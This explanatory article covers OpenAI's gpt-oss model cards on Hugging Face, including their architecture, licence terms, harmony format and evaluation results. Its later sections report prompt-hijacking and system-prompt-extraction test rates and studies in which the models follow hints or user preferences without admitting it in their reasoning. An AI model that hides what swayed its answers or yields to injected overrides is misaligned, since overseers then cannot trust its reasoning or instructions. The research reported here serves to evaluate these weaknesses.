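# The Hugging Face Model Cards for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b

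## What are the gpt-oss models, and what do their Hugging Face cards say?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two language models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Both are reasoning models, which means that they write out a chain of thought before they answer. Both are also open-weight: anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model on their own hardware, without going through OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the training data or the training code. People often call such models "open source" all the same. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) has that term in its title and "open-weights release" in its first sentence, and the second is the accurate one.

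Hugging Face is a website where companies and researchers share models. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change, and the site displays its README file on the repository's front page. The README serves as the model card, the short description that a would-be user sees first. OpenAI wrote one for each gpt-oss model. It also published a much longer document on training and safety tests, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Because both are called model cards, "the card" here means the README on Hugging Face, and "the report" means the longer document.

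The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls them OpenAI's first open-weights release of any kind since GPT-2, but OpenAI's Hugging Face profile lists two other open models that came out after it. Whisper transcribes speech, and CLIP matches images with text.

### Two mixture-of-experts models

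Both models are transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models, and both are of the mixture-of-experts type. An ordinary transformer runs every token (a word or a piece of one) through all of its parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model each layer holds many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router. The router computes a score for every expert, and the layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The gpt-oss models run four experts per token in each layer. The rest of the design follows from the figures that OpenAI gives in the report:

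| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts run per token | 4 | 4 |
| Total parameters | 116.83 billion | 20.91 billion |
| Parameters in the expert blocks | 114.71 billion | 19.12 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.13 billion | 3.61 billion |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |

The "active" figure is the number of parameters the model uses to process one token, and it can be calculated from the other figures. For each token, the 120b uses 4 of its 128 experts, or one thirty-second of 114.71 billion parameters, which is 3.58 billion. Attention, the part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens, adds 0.96 billion, all used for every token. The matrix that turns the network's final state into scores for the next token adds about 0.58 billion. The total is 5.12 billion, compared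 with OpenAI's figure of 5.13 billion. The same calculation for the 20b gives 2.39 + 0.64 + 0.58 = 3.61 billion.

The smaller model has less than a fifth as many parameters as the larger one, but it uses about 70% as many on each token. The two therefore differ far more in the memory they need than in the computation. All the experts have to stay loaded, even though most are idle at any moment, because the router may send the next token to any of them.

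OpenAI trained both models on trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, and the smaller one took just over a tenth of that. In a second stage, post-training, OpenAI taught the models to reason and use tools, with reinforcement learning similar to that used for its o3 model. They read and write only text, their knowledge stops at June 2024, and they can take in up to 131,072 tokens at once. None of these facts is in the card. The missing training hours hardly matter, but the knowledge cutoff and the context length are among the first things a developer would want to look up.

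### What the card contains

In the card, OpenAI recommends the 120b for "production, general purpose, high reasoning use cases" and the 20b for jobs that need quick responses, run locally or are specialized. It also warns that neither model works correctly without the harmony format, the message layout it used to train them.

OpenAI then lists six highlights. The first is the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The second is reasoning effort, which the user can set to low, medium or high. The third is full access to the chain of thought, which OpenAI says is not meant for end users. The fourth is fine-tuning, further training on the user's own data. The fifth is a set of "agentic" capabilities: calling functions that a developer defines, browsing the web, running Python code, and Structured Outputs (answers in a data format that the developer fixes in advance). The sixth is MXFP4, a compressed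 number format that lets the models fit on modest hardware.

The tool use described in the fifth highlight requires software outside the model, because the weights alone cannot open a web page. OpenAI trained the models to write calls to a search function or a Python tool, and it supplies basic reference code that carries out those calls. Whoever runs the model has to connect it to that code.

Most of each card is instructions for running the model. OpenAI gives commands for Transformers (Hugging Face's Python library), vLLM (software for serving a model to many users), its own reference code in PyTorch and Triton, and the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio. A few of these passages look like they came from a template. The 120b card presents Ollama as the choice for "consumer hardware", then gives the command for a model that takes up more than 60 GiB. In both cards, the download command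 saves the weights to a folder named after the model, but two commands later the chat command loads them from a folder called `model/`, so a reader who pastes the commands unchanged has to fix the path.

The card ends with short sections on reasoning levels, tool use and fine-tuning, and an entry for citing the report. OpenAI describes three reasoning levels, from "fast responses for general dialogue" at low to "deep and detailed analysis" at high. Users set the level with a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: high". The card's text has no measurements of what the setting does.

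The report shows large gains from higher reasoning effort. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, OpenAI measured the 120b without tools at 50.4% on low effort, 80.0% on medium and 92.5% on high. The 20b scored 37.1%, 72.1% and 91.7%. At high effort the 20b nearly matches the 120b, but it uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning on an average AIME problem to do so. The gap is wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on stored knowledge, where the 120b scored 80.1% on high and the 20b 71.5%. More effort does not always raise scores. On the airline part of Tau-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the 20b scored 42.6% on medium and 38.0% on high.

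The two cards are nearly identical, and neither gives a fact about its own model that the other leaves out. In the 20b card, OpenAI changes the logo, the model's name in the commands and a note on which model the page is about. It also swaps the order in which the sentence on fine-tuning mentions the two models. In both versions, the 20b can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware and the 120b on "a single H100 node", meaning one server, usually with eight H100 chips.

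### Does the larger model fit on one GPU?

Of everything in the card, the statement that the 120b runs on a single 80GB GPU is the easiest to check by hand. It rests on MXFP4. This format stores weights in blocks of 32. Each weight gets 4 bits, and the whole block shares one 8-bit scale factor that multiplies every number in it. Eight bits spread over 32 weights come to a quarter of a bit each, hence 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI used the format for the expert weights alone and kept the remaining 2.12 billion parameters at 16 bits:

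- Experts: 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 60.94 GB
- Everything else: 2.12 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 4.24 GB
- Total: 65.18 GB, or 60.7 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB)

The report gives the size of gpt-oss-120b as 60.8 GiB, which matches the 65.3 GB total of the fifteen main weight files in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository. At 16 bits throughout, the model would take 233.7 GB, or 217.6 GiB, and its weights alone would almost fill three 80GB GPUs. The saving is so large because the experts, which are stored at lower precision, hold 98% of the parameters. For gpt-oss-20b, the same arithmetic gives 12.8 GiB, which also matches the reported size.

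A running model also needs working memory, mostly for the keys and values that attention stores for each earlier token. OpenAI designed the models to keep this small. Half of the layers look back over only 128 tokens, so they use a negligible amount. Each of the other layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 64 numbers, which takes 2 KiB at 16 bits per number. The 120b has 18 such layers, so a full context of 131,072 tokens takes 4.5 GiB, and an 80GB GPU has room for that.

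The 20b is a tighter fit, since its twelve full-attention layers need 3 GiB for a full context, bringing the total to 15.8 GiB before the software's own overhead. The claim that it runs "within 16GB of memory" is therefore fair for ordinary conversations, but probably not for the longest inputs unless the user also compresses the keys and values.

The full *gpt-oss-120b* repository from OpenAI takes up 196 GB of disk space and the *gpt-oss-20b* repository 41.3 GB, each about three times the size of its main weight files. This is probably because two extra folders, "original" and "metal", each hold another copy of the weights. The card's download command fetches only the "original" folder.

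### How the text changed

OpenAI revised the cards several times in their first weeks. The 20b's README began as a three-line stub with little more than the licence tag. OpenAI replaced it in an edit titled *Add model card*, which described both models as "trained with native MXFP4 precision for the MoE layer" (MoE means mixture-of-experts) and named only the H100 as suitable hardware for the 120b. This version had no citation, and its link to the report was labelled "System card".

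OpenAI made the changes in steps. *gpt*, a proposal by the user xaibie to restore older wording, preserves an intermediate version that already mentions AMD's MI300X beside the H100 but still has the "native" phrase. OpenAI then rewrote that phrase, probably on Hugging Face by 13 August 2025, when Cherrytest (2025) copied the rewrite to a mirror of the repository in *Update README.md*. A copy of the repository on Hugging Face shows that the last edit added the citation and changed the link, by then labelled "Model card", to the report's page on a preprint server. Hugging Face's file lists give ages instead of dates, but copies of OpenAI's lists from October 2025 show that the latest README edits were about two months old, which dates them to August.

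The most important revision is to the MXFP4 line. Readers of the first version could easily think OpenAI had trained the models in 4-bit precision from the start. In the revised card, OpenAI writes that it "post-trained" them with MXFP4 quantization of the expert weights, so the compression came after the initial training, which matches the report. OpenAI also added that all evaluations used the same quantization, so by its account the published scores are for the models people download. Compression usually reduces accuracy, so scores measured at full precision could slightly overstate the performance of a compressed release.

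The revised hardware line adds AMD's MI300X as an example of "a single 80GB GPU". The addition is useful because the MI300X can run the 120b, but the chip is an odd example because it has 192 GB of memory.

In May 2026, the gpt-oss-20b page still carried the August 2025 text, some of which had become dated. Hugging Face's own instructions at the top of the page were for installing the ordinary version of vLLM, while OpenAI's instructions further down were still for a special pre-release build for gpt-oss. The page listed 7,394,917 downloads for the previous month. Hugging Face counts file requests, so automated systems that repeatedly fetch the model raise the number, making it a poor measure of how many people use the model.

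The May 2026 page also shows benchmark results next to the card, with six scores on GPQA Diamond and two on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. All eight match the report to the decimal, but this is weak confirmation because they were probably copied from the report rather than measured again. A Hugging Face employee proposed such entries for the 120b in March 2026 (SaylorTwift, in *Add evaluation results from GPT-OSS paper*). A similar proposal on OpenAI's repository page cites the report as the source of its score, 52.6% on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort.

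In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, versions of the two models fine-tuned to classify text against a developer's own safety policy. On their Hugging Face cards, OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for any other purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-120b, on the model's page for developers, as its most powerful open-weight model.

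## What do the licence and the usage policy allow and require?

Two files in each gpt-oss repository set the terms of use. One is the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that the card lists first among its highlights. The other, USAGE_POLICY, is two sentences by OpenAI. Together they allow almost any lawful use of the models, including selling products built on them.

### What Apache 2.0 grants

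The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, released the licence in January 2004 with software in mind. The full text has nine sections and appears in SPDX's public catalogue of licences as *Apache License 2.0*. Under section 2, each contributor (here OpenAI) gives everyone a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the work, change it, distribute it and license it on to others.

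Section 3 adds a patent licence, which is needed because a patent can stop someone from using a method even if they have permission to copy the code. The patent licence covers only patent claims that the contributor has the right to license and that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work it was added to. A user's patent licence ends on the day the user files a lawsuit alleging that the work infringes a patent. The licence treats a company and everything under common control with it as one user, so a suit by one subsidiary would end the patent licence for the whole group, but not the copyright licence.

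In return, section 4 sets conditions for anyone who passes the work on, changed or unchanged:

- Give recipients a copy of the licence.
- Put a prominent notice on any file they have changed.
- Keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that still apply.
- Pass on the attributions in the NOTICE file, if the work came with one. The gpt-oss-120b repository has no such file.

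These conditions apply only to distribution. A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b and runs it behind its own website does not distribute copies of the model, so it does not have to meet them.

Under section 7 of the licence, the work comes "as is", without warranties of any kind. Under section 8, contributors are not liable for damages unless the law requires it. The licence does not grant permission to use OpenAI's name and trademarks, except to describe where the work came from (section 6).

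### Is there really no copyleft and no patent risk?

In both cards, OpenAI says the licence lets people build "without copyleft restrictions or patent risk". The claim about copyleft is correct. Copyleft is a condition in some open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), that anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, and Section 4 expressly lets people put their own terms on their modifications or on a derivative work as a whole. A company can therefore sell a fine-tuned gpt-oss model under a proprietary licence, as long as it also meets the conditions above.

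The second half is overstated, because OpenAI can license only patents that it controls, and much of the models' design came from elsewhere. Outside researchers developed rotary position embeddings, which tell the network where each token stands in the text, and grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. If another company held a patent covering part of the design, the Apache licence would not stop it from suing a gpt-oss user. The licence would not give that user a claim against OpenAI either, because section 7 excludes any warranty of non-infringement.

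Even OpenAI's own patents pose some risk. The grant covers only patents that the released model necessarily infringes, so a developer who adds other components to it could still infringe an OpenAI patent on the larger system. It would be accurate to claim only that users face no patent risk from OpenAI over the models themselves, provided they don't first bring a patent suit over them.

This doesn't make gpt-oss riskier than other Apache-licensed software, since no licensor can grant rights to other people's patents. But OpenAI also tells developers on the models' product page not to worry about patent risk, and a company planning to build a product on gpt-oss should not treat that as legal clearance.

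### The two-sentence usage policy

In the policy's first sentence, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically" and wants to maximize their control over how they do so. The second sentence contains the only obligation, which is that by using the model "you agree to comply with all applicable law." The policy lists no banned uses and sets no penalty for breaking it. Hugging Face fairly called it "minimal" in its launch post.

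OpenAI doesn't mention the usage policy in the text of either card or on the product page. In the introduction to its report, however, it describes the models as available under the Apache licence "and our gpt-oss usage policy". On its help page, it goes further and makes the broad rights under Apache 2.0 "subject to" the policy. Users who run the download command from the card receive neither the policy nor the licence, because the command fetches only the "original" folder and both files are outside it.

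OpenAI does not seem to have given the usage policy file much attention. The copy in the gpt-oss-20b repository at first named gpt-oss-120b, so its requirement to obey the law literally applied to using the other model. A user called Enes proposed a correction on the repository within a few weeks of the release, and OpenAI accepted it. *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, credited to dkundel-openai and Enes, changed only "120b" to "20b".

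OpenAI's hosted products come with much longer rules, the Usage Policies, which OpenAI did not attach to gpt-oss. ConductAtlas' *GPT Must Comply With Usage Policies*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms, records that OpenAI's Service Terms bind even the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build. OpenAI has long used the Usage Policies to restrict some legal activities, such as political campaigning. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default, but neither the licence nor gpt-oss's two-sentence usage policy forbids users from removing that behaviour through further training.

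On its help page, OpenAI invites people to report gpt-oss output that "violates our policies", but doesn't specify which policies. The only policy it attached to the models has no rules about content beyond those in the law.

### A condition of use, or a reminder?

The second sentence of the policy might add a condition to the Apache licence, or it might only restate duties that users already have. If a user breaks the law with gpt-oss, the authorities can respond in either case. If the policy is a binding condition, OpenAI could also argue that the user had broken an agreement with the company.

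OpenAI's wording suggests that following the usage policy is a condition of using the models. "You agree" is contract language, and lawyers usually introduce a limit on a right with "subject to", the phrase on the help page. Apache 2.0 does not stop a copyright owner from also asking for a separate promise. Version 3 of the GPL lets recipients remove further restrictions added to it, but Apache 2.0 has no equivalent clause.

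The text of the Apache licence, however, suggests that a user who breaks the policy would keep the rights granted by Apache 2.0, even if the policy is a binding promise. Section 1 defines "License" as the terms in sections 1 to 9, so a separate file is not part of it. The copyright grant is irrevocable, and no clause ends it if a user breaks an unrelated law. Even the NOTICE file, which the licence does provide for, is for information only and cannot change the terms.

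Open-source terms have mentioned the law before. *Right to Use*, a section of the book *Open Source Licensing*, discusses two licences that allow every use not restricted "by this License or by law". This wording is meant to protect the licensor by making the user, not the licensor, responsible for obeying export controls or product safety rules. OpenAI may have had the same aim.

An older dispute shows why some people object to anything stronger. Apple once told users of its open-source licence that they "must" comply with export control laws. Linux Today's *The APSL and Export Controls* asked whether this was now a duty to Apple as well as to the US government. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, also objects to binding conditions of this kind. Its *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* says a licence may warn users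 about export restrictions and remind them to obey the law, but may not incorporate such restrictions itself.

Neither the OSI nor any lawyer appears to have published a view on the gpt-oss usage policy, and no court ruling on it is known. The closest thing to an authority is *Generative Tooling Terms Reviewed*, a draft from the Apache Software Foundation, which wrote the licence. Its reviewers checked whether the terms of AI tools restrict what people may do with the output. In August 2026 they cleared gpt-oss-20b, which they listed simply as Apache-2.0, without commenting on the policy. Google released its Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0 with a link to a prohibited use policy, and the reviewers concluded that this policy is not part of the Apache grant. The same reasoning should apply to OpenAI's policy. However, the draft is not yet official guidance, and the reviewers were not trying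 to settle whether such a policy binds the person who runs the model.

The reminder reading therefore looks stronger as far as the licence goes. However, Apache 2.0 licenses a "work of authorship", and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which come from an automated training process. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* calls the use of software licences for AI models "less than ideal" for reasons like this. If copyright did not protect the weights, nobody would need a copyright licence to use them, and OpenAI would have to rely more on whatever users had agreed to, which would be at most a promise to obey the law.

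### What happens when others pass the models on

The chipmaker NVIDIA distributes gpt-oss in packages built for its own hardware. Its catalogue names OpenAI as the publisher of gpt-oss-120b but places the model's use under the NVIDIA Open Model License, with "Apache 2.0" under "Additional Information". The licence field on the same page reads "NVIDIA proprietary". The terms for gpt-oss-20b, also published under OpenAI's name, are worded more clearly, with NVIDIA's own licence covering the release and Apache 2.0 covering the "underlying model". NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists two other sets of terms for a hosted trial of the 20b, the API Trial Terms of Service and the NVIDIA Community Model License.

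NVIDIA does not mention OpenAI's usage policy on any of the three pages, but on the 120b page it adds its own sentence making users responsible for complying with the law. In both catalogue entries, it copies the card's list of highlights but omits the one about the Apache licence.

Section 4 permits much of this, because it lets NVIDIA set terms for its own additions and for a derivative work as a whole. NVIDIA cannot take back the rights to the original weights that OpenAI has already granted to everyone. A developer who wants only the Apache terms can download the model from OpenAI's repository.

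The policy file is even easier to lose. Kenan023214 removed it from a derivative repository on Hugging Face in *Delete USAGE_POLICY*. The Apache licence does not seem to prohibit this. It requires redistributors to pass on the licence and certain copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices, and a promise to obey the law is not one of these. Someone who downloads the model from that repository may never learn that OpenAI asked for the promise, which would make it hard to argue that they agreed to it.

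OpenAI's usage policy is a fixed text, and people who redistribute the models are not required to pass it on. Other developers attach restrictions that are meant to apply to later recipients too. The Apache Software Foundation's reviewers found that Meta's acceptable-use policy still applies when people redistribute Llama 4, and that the licence for the original DeepSeek-V3 requires people who redistribute the model to impose the same restrictions on recipients. In a talk at an OSI event, Toscano (2025, *State of the Source at ATO 2025*) pointed out that some companies keep their policies on external web pages, where the terms can change.

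### Why "open-weight" and not "open source"?

OpenAI avoids calling the models open source, although Apache 2.0 is an OSI-approved open-source licence. On its help page, OpenAI does not give a yes or no answer to the question "Are these models 'open source'?" It defines "open-weight" in the usual way and adds that some surrounding infrastructure or tooling may remain proprietary. It does not mention the training data, which is the larger gap.

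An open licence on the source code makes ordinary software mostly open, because a programmer who has the code can study and change everything the program does. An open licence on a model's weights achieves less, because developers can fine-tune the weights but can't use them alone to find out what the model was trained on or to retrain it from scratch.

The OSI therefore wrote a separate definition for AI and published the first version on 28 October 2024. An open-source AI system must come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the definition covers the weights and requires the complete source code used to train and run the system. Developers do not have to release the training data, but the OSI asks for enough detail about it that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent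 system".

OpenAI falls far short of this with gpt-oss. Its report describes the pretraining data in a few sentences, which give little more than the rough size, the main subjects and the fact that OpenAI filtered the text for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. For the post-training data, the report mentions problems from "coding, math, science, and more". A skilled person could not rebuild the dataset from these descriptions. In the European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares how open AI models are, the *GPT OSS* entry leaves the fields for training data and training code blank and lists the licence as "Apache 2.0 license for model weights only".

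Many other developers also release open models without the "data recipe" the OSI asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. A footnote confusingly lists the ten points of the OSI's older software definition, which has no data requirement, but the finding makes sense only under the OSI's AI definition. Fuller disclosure is possible, however. In the report's introduction, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code.

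## Why must the models be run in the harmony format, and what does access to their reasoning give?

A language model continues one long string of tokens, so chat software has to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The model learns what these marks mean during training. Harmony is the set of marks OpenAI used for gpt-oss. It also separates the model's reasoning from its answer, so developers depend on it whether they want to read the reasoning or hide it from users.

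### How a harmony conversation works

Each harmony message has a header and a body. Special tokens, which OpenAI added to the models' vocabulary for this purpose, mark the start of the message, the start of the body and the end. The header gives the author's role, and there are five of these:

- System: basic settings such as the date, the reasoning effort and the available channels.
- Developer: instructions and function definitions from whoever builds the application. Most people would call this the system prompt.
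- User: the person asking.
- Assistant: the model.
- Tool: the output of a program that the model has called.

If instructions conflict, the model should follow the role that comes first in this list.

The model's messages also carry a channel, which shows who should see them. Reasoning goes to "analysis", function calls go to "commentary" and the answer for the user goes to "final". Before calling a tool, the model can also use commentary to show the user a short plan.

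The appendix to OpenAI's report includes an example about the weather. The system message identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff and the current date. It also sets reasoning to low, lists the three channels and directs function calls to the commentary channel. The developer message specifies a friendly tone and defines one function, `get_current_weather`, which takes a place and, optionally, a temperature unit (Celsius or Fahrenheit). The user asks what the weather is like in SF. The software then starts an assistant message for the model to complete.

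The model writes one sentence on the analysis channel, noting that it needs the weather function. It then opens a message on the commentary channel, addresses it to the function, labels its contents as JSON (a standard format for structured data) and gives the location as San Francisco. It closes the message with a special token that means "call". The software then has to stop the model, run the function and add the result as a tool message. The model can then write its reply on the final channel and end it with a different token, "return".

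The function names in the printed example don't match. The developer message defines `get_current_weather`, but the model calls `get_weather`, so software that looks functions up by name would return an error. The sample code in OpenAI's harmony guide has a similar mismatch, with a call to `get_weather` and a result from `lookup_weather`.

In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide from the day of the release, OpenAI tells developers to delete all analysis messages, which contain the model's reasoning, before the next turn if the model has given a final answer. Earlier function calls can stay. If the model's last message was a tool call, developers should keep the reasoning since the previous final answer, because the model is still in the middle of the task.

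OpenAI presents this trimming as part of using the format properly, which suggests that the models mostly saw trimmed conversations in training. Trimming also saves space in the context window. At high effort, the 20b model's reasoning runs to over 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, so the reasoning for six or seven problems would fill the window.

### Do the models really fail without harmony?

Most users need not act on the card's warning about the harmony format. According to the description of OpenAI's harmony library, people who use gpt-oss through a hosting provider, Ollama or vLLM can leave the formatting to that software. The warning affects them only if the software's developers made a mistake, as several did in August 2025.

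Some of the mistakes were in OpenAI's own repositories. Each contains a chat template, a script that turns a list of messages into harmony text. In a discussion on the gpt-oss-120b page, a user called zhuexe compared the template with the published guide and found that the template kept old reasoning in front of tool calls. It also treated anything the model wrote before a tool call as private reasoning, even a plan meant for the user. A maintainer replied that the template followed the output of the harmony library instead of the guide, because much had been changing during development.

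The most serious problem zhuexe found was that a settings file left the "call" token off the list of tokens that end generation. Without it, the model keeps writing after its function call instead of waiting for the result, and "kind of goes off the rails". dkundel-openai and Cuenca added the token to the 120b's settings, and the file list for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows the same change along with an update to the chat template. Because generation now ends at the first call, the model can't request two functions at once.

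Another user, ShaohonChen, complained that the template closed earlier answers with the "end" token, while the guide called for "return". An OpenAI employee, posting as dkundel-openai, replied that the template was right and the guide was wrong, and proposed a correction.

These cases support the warning for tool use, where a single missing token can make the model fail. They are weaker evidence for ordinary conversation, since none of these errors would stop the model from answering a simple question. They also involve only partial errors, and none is a controlled comparison of the same model with and without harmony.

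### Why did the same model score differently on different hosts?

Because anyone can host gpt-oss, users can buy access to the same weights from many companies. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high effort on AIME 2025, 32 times per host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the results and, on 20 August, an update:

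| Host | First results | 20 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |
| Google Vertex | not shown | 83.3% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so Azure's first score was four problems below the leaders'. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Azure's scores before and after the fix almost exactly match OpenAI's own figures for the 120b without tools, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, so the mistake provided an outside check on what the effort setting does.

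A higher setting works by making the chain of thought longer on average. On most tasks, OpenAI found roughly log-linear returns, so each doubling of the length adds a similar number of points. High effort therefore takes a lot of computation. A Python tool can raise the score with less, at least in mathematics. With tools, the 120b reached 91.6% on AIME 2025 at medium effort, close to its score at high effort without them.

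CompactifAI's very low score probably has a different cause, because the company sells heavily compressed versions of models. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's result. Amazon's later score of 80.0% would be consistent with the fault Azure had, but nobody had confirmed this.

The AIME test did not involve tools, so it could not detect the function-call errors that harmony mistakes are most likely to cause. Fireworks AI, one of the hosts, reported higher tool-calling scores after it fixed a bug in the harmony tokenizer. It concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its results by 5 to 10%, but it was advertising its service and conceded that a different test setup might explain the gap.

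Liang (2025) recorded on 7 August, two days after the release, that OpenAI's Romain Huet had confirmed small differences in performance and correctness between providers. On 11 August, OpenAI published a guide to verifying gpt-oss implementations. It also added a compatibility test to its code repository. The card's text mentions neither, though a developer choosing a host would probably find them more useful than the general warning about harmony.

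### How well does the role ranking hold?

The ranking of roles matters most when different people write the messages. A hosting company may let its customers write the developer message, and those customers may let the public write the user message. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user message.

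OpenAI then tested whether users could get around this. In the hijacking test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say so anyway. In the extraction test, the user tries to obtain the exact system prompt. The other tests have the model guard a phrase or a password. The scores are the share of attempts that the model resisted:

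| Test | Role giving the protected instruction | 120b | 20b | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-injection hijacking | System | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| System prompt extraction | System | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Phrase protection | System | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Phrase protection | Developer | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password protection | System | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
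| Password protection | Developer | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI offers only as a hosted service. The hijacking attempts worked on the 20b 36.1% of the time, more than four times as often as on o4-mini. The 120b revealed its system prompt in 16.8% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. The 20b protected its system prompt better than the 120b did, so model size does not explain all the differences.

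OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand the gap. It says the gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o4-mini, so the weakness is mainly that users can override the system message. It concludes that developers may be less able to stop a jailbreak by adding instructions to that message, though they can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

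Fine-tuning is an option, but developers must do it themselves, and those who have read only the card would not know there was a problem. With failure rates this high, putting secrets in a gpt-oss system prompt would be unwise. The tests also leave out tools, the lowest role in the ranking. All the attacks tested come from the user, but an agent that browses the web may also encounter hostile instructions in a tool's output.

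### What does full access to the chain of thought mean?

According to OpenAI's guide to the raw chain of thought, the company's hosted models did not return this text through Chat Completions, its older programming interface. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read all of it.

OpenAI also put no direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought when training gpt-oss, because its earlier research had found that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave. It hoped this would let developers monitor the reasoning and researchers study it. Training that rewards good answers still indirectly shapes the reasoning that leads to them.

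However, the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's content policies. In the report, OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize it before showing it to users. In the card, OpenAI says only that the text is "not intended to be shown to end users" and gives no reason. OpenAI's developer page for the 120b repeats the rest of that highlight word for word but omits the warning.

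The omission matters because OpenAI asks hosts to return the reasoning by default in Chat Completions, in a separate field, unless the request excludes it. A developer who has read only the developer page would receive the reasoning without any warning about it. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the reasoning is ordinary text that only harmony's markers separate from the answer, and that user interfaces have to detect it. An interface that does not would display the reasoning as if it were part of the answer.

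### Does the reasoning justify "increased trust in outputs"?

OpenAI says in the card that access to the reasoning brings "easier debugging and increased trust in outputs". In the weather example, a developer debugging the call could read in the analysis channel that the model was looking for a function under the wrong name. The case for trust is less clear, because it depends on whether the reasoning shows what actually led to the answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness.

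A common test is to slip a hint into a question and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b, with 498 multiple-choice questions. There were six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or information that the model should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged its influence. Overall acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. The models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

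Young also found a good reason to give developers access to the reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain, because Young's three classification methods gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

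Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report more specific results for gpt-oss in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, a study of how models adapt to a user's opinions. They tested fifteen open-weight models, including both sizes of gpt-oss. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also receives a sign of the user's politics, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The sign is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

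The researchers counted how often the answer took the user's side and, when it did, how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. They left out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gpt-oss models stood out because they often followed the preference but rarely recorded doing so.

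In the hardest condition, with raw material in a tool's output, two other models (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling) followed the preference without recording it in 24.7% of cases at their lower effort settings. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b was slightly higher at every effort level, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This is a particular problem for agents, because much of what they read comes from tools.

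Higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss less likely to adopt a user's preference without recording it in its reasoning. Between medium and high effort, the 120b's rate fell by 4.9 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the condition, while its reasoning grew about sixfold. Its answers followed the user's preference about as often as before, so almost all of the improvement came from the model recording the decision more often. Gema and colleagues could not rule out that longer reasoning gave the AI judge that scored it more chances to find a suitable phrase. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning did not reliably help.

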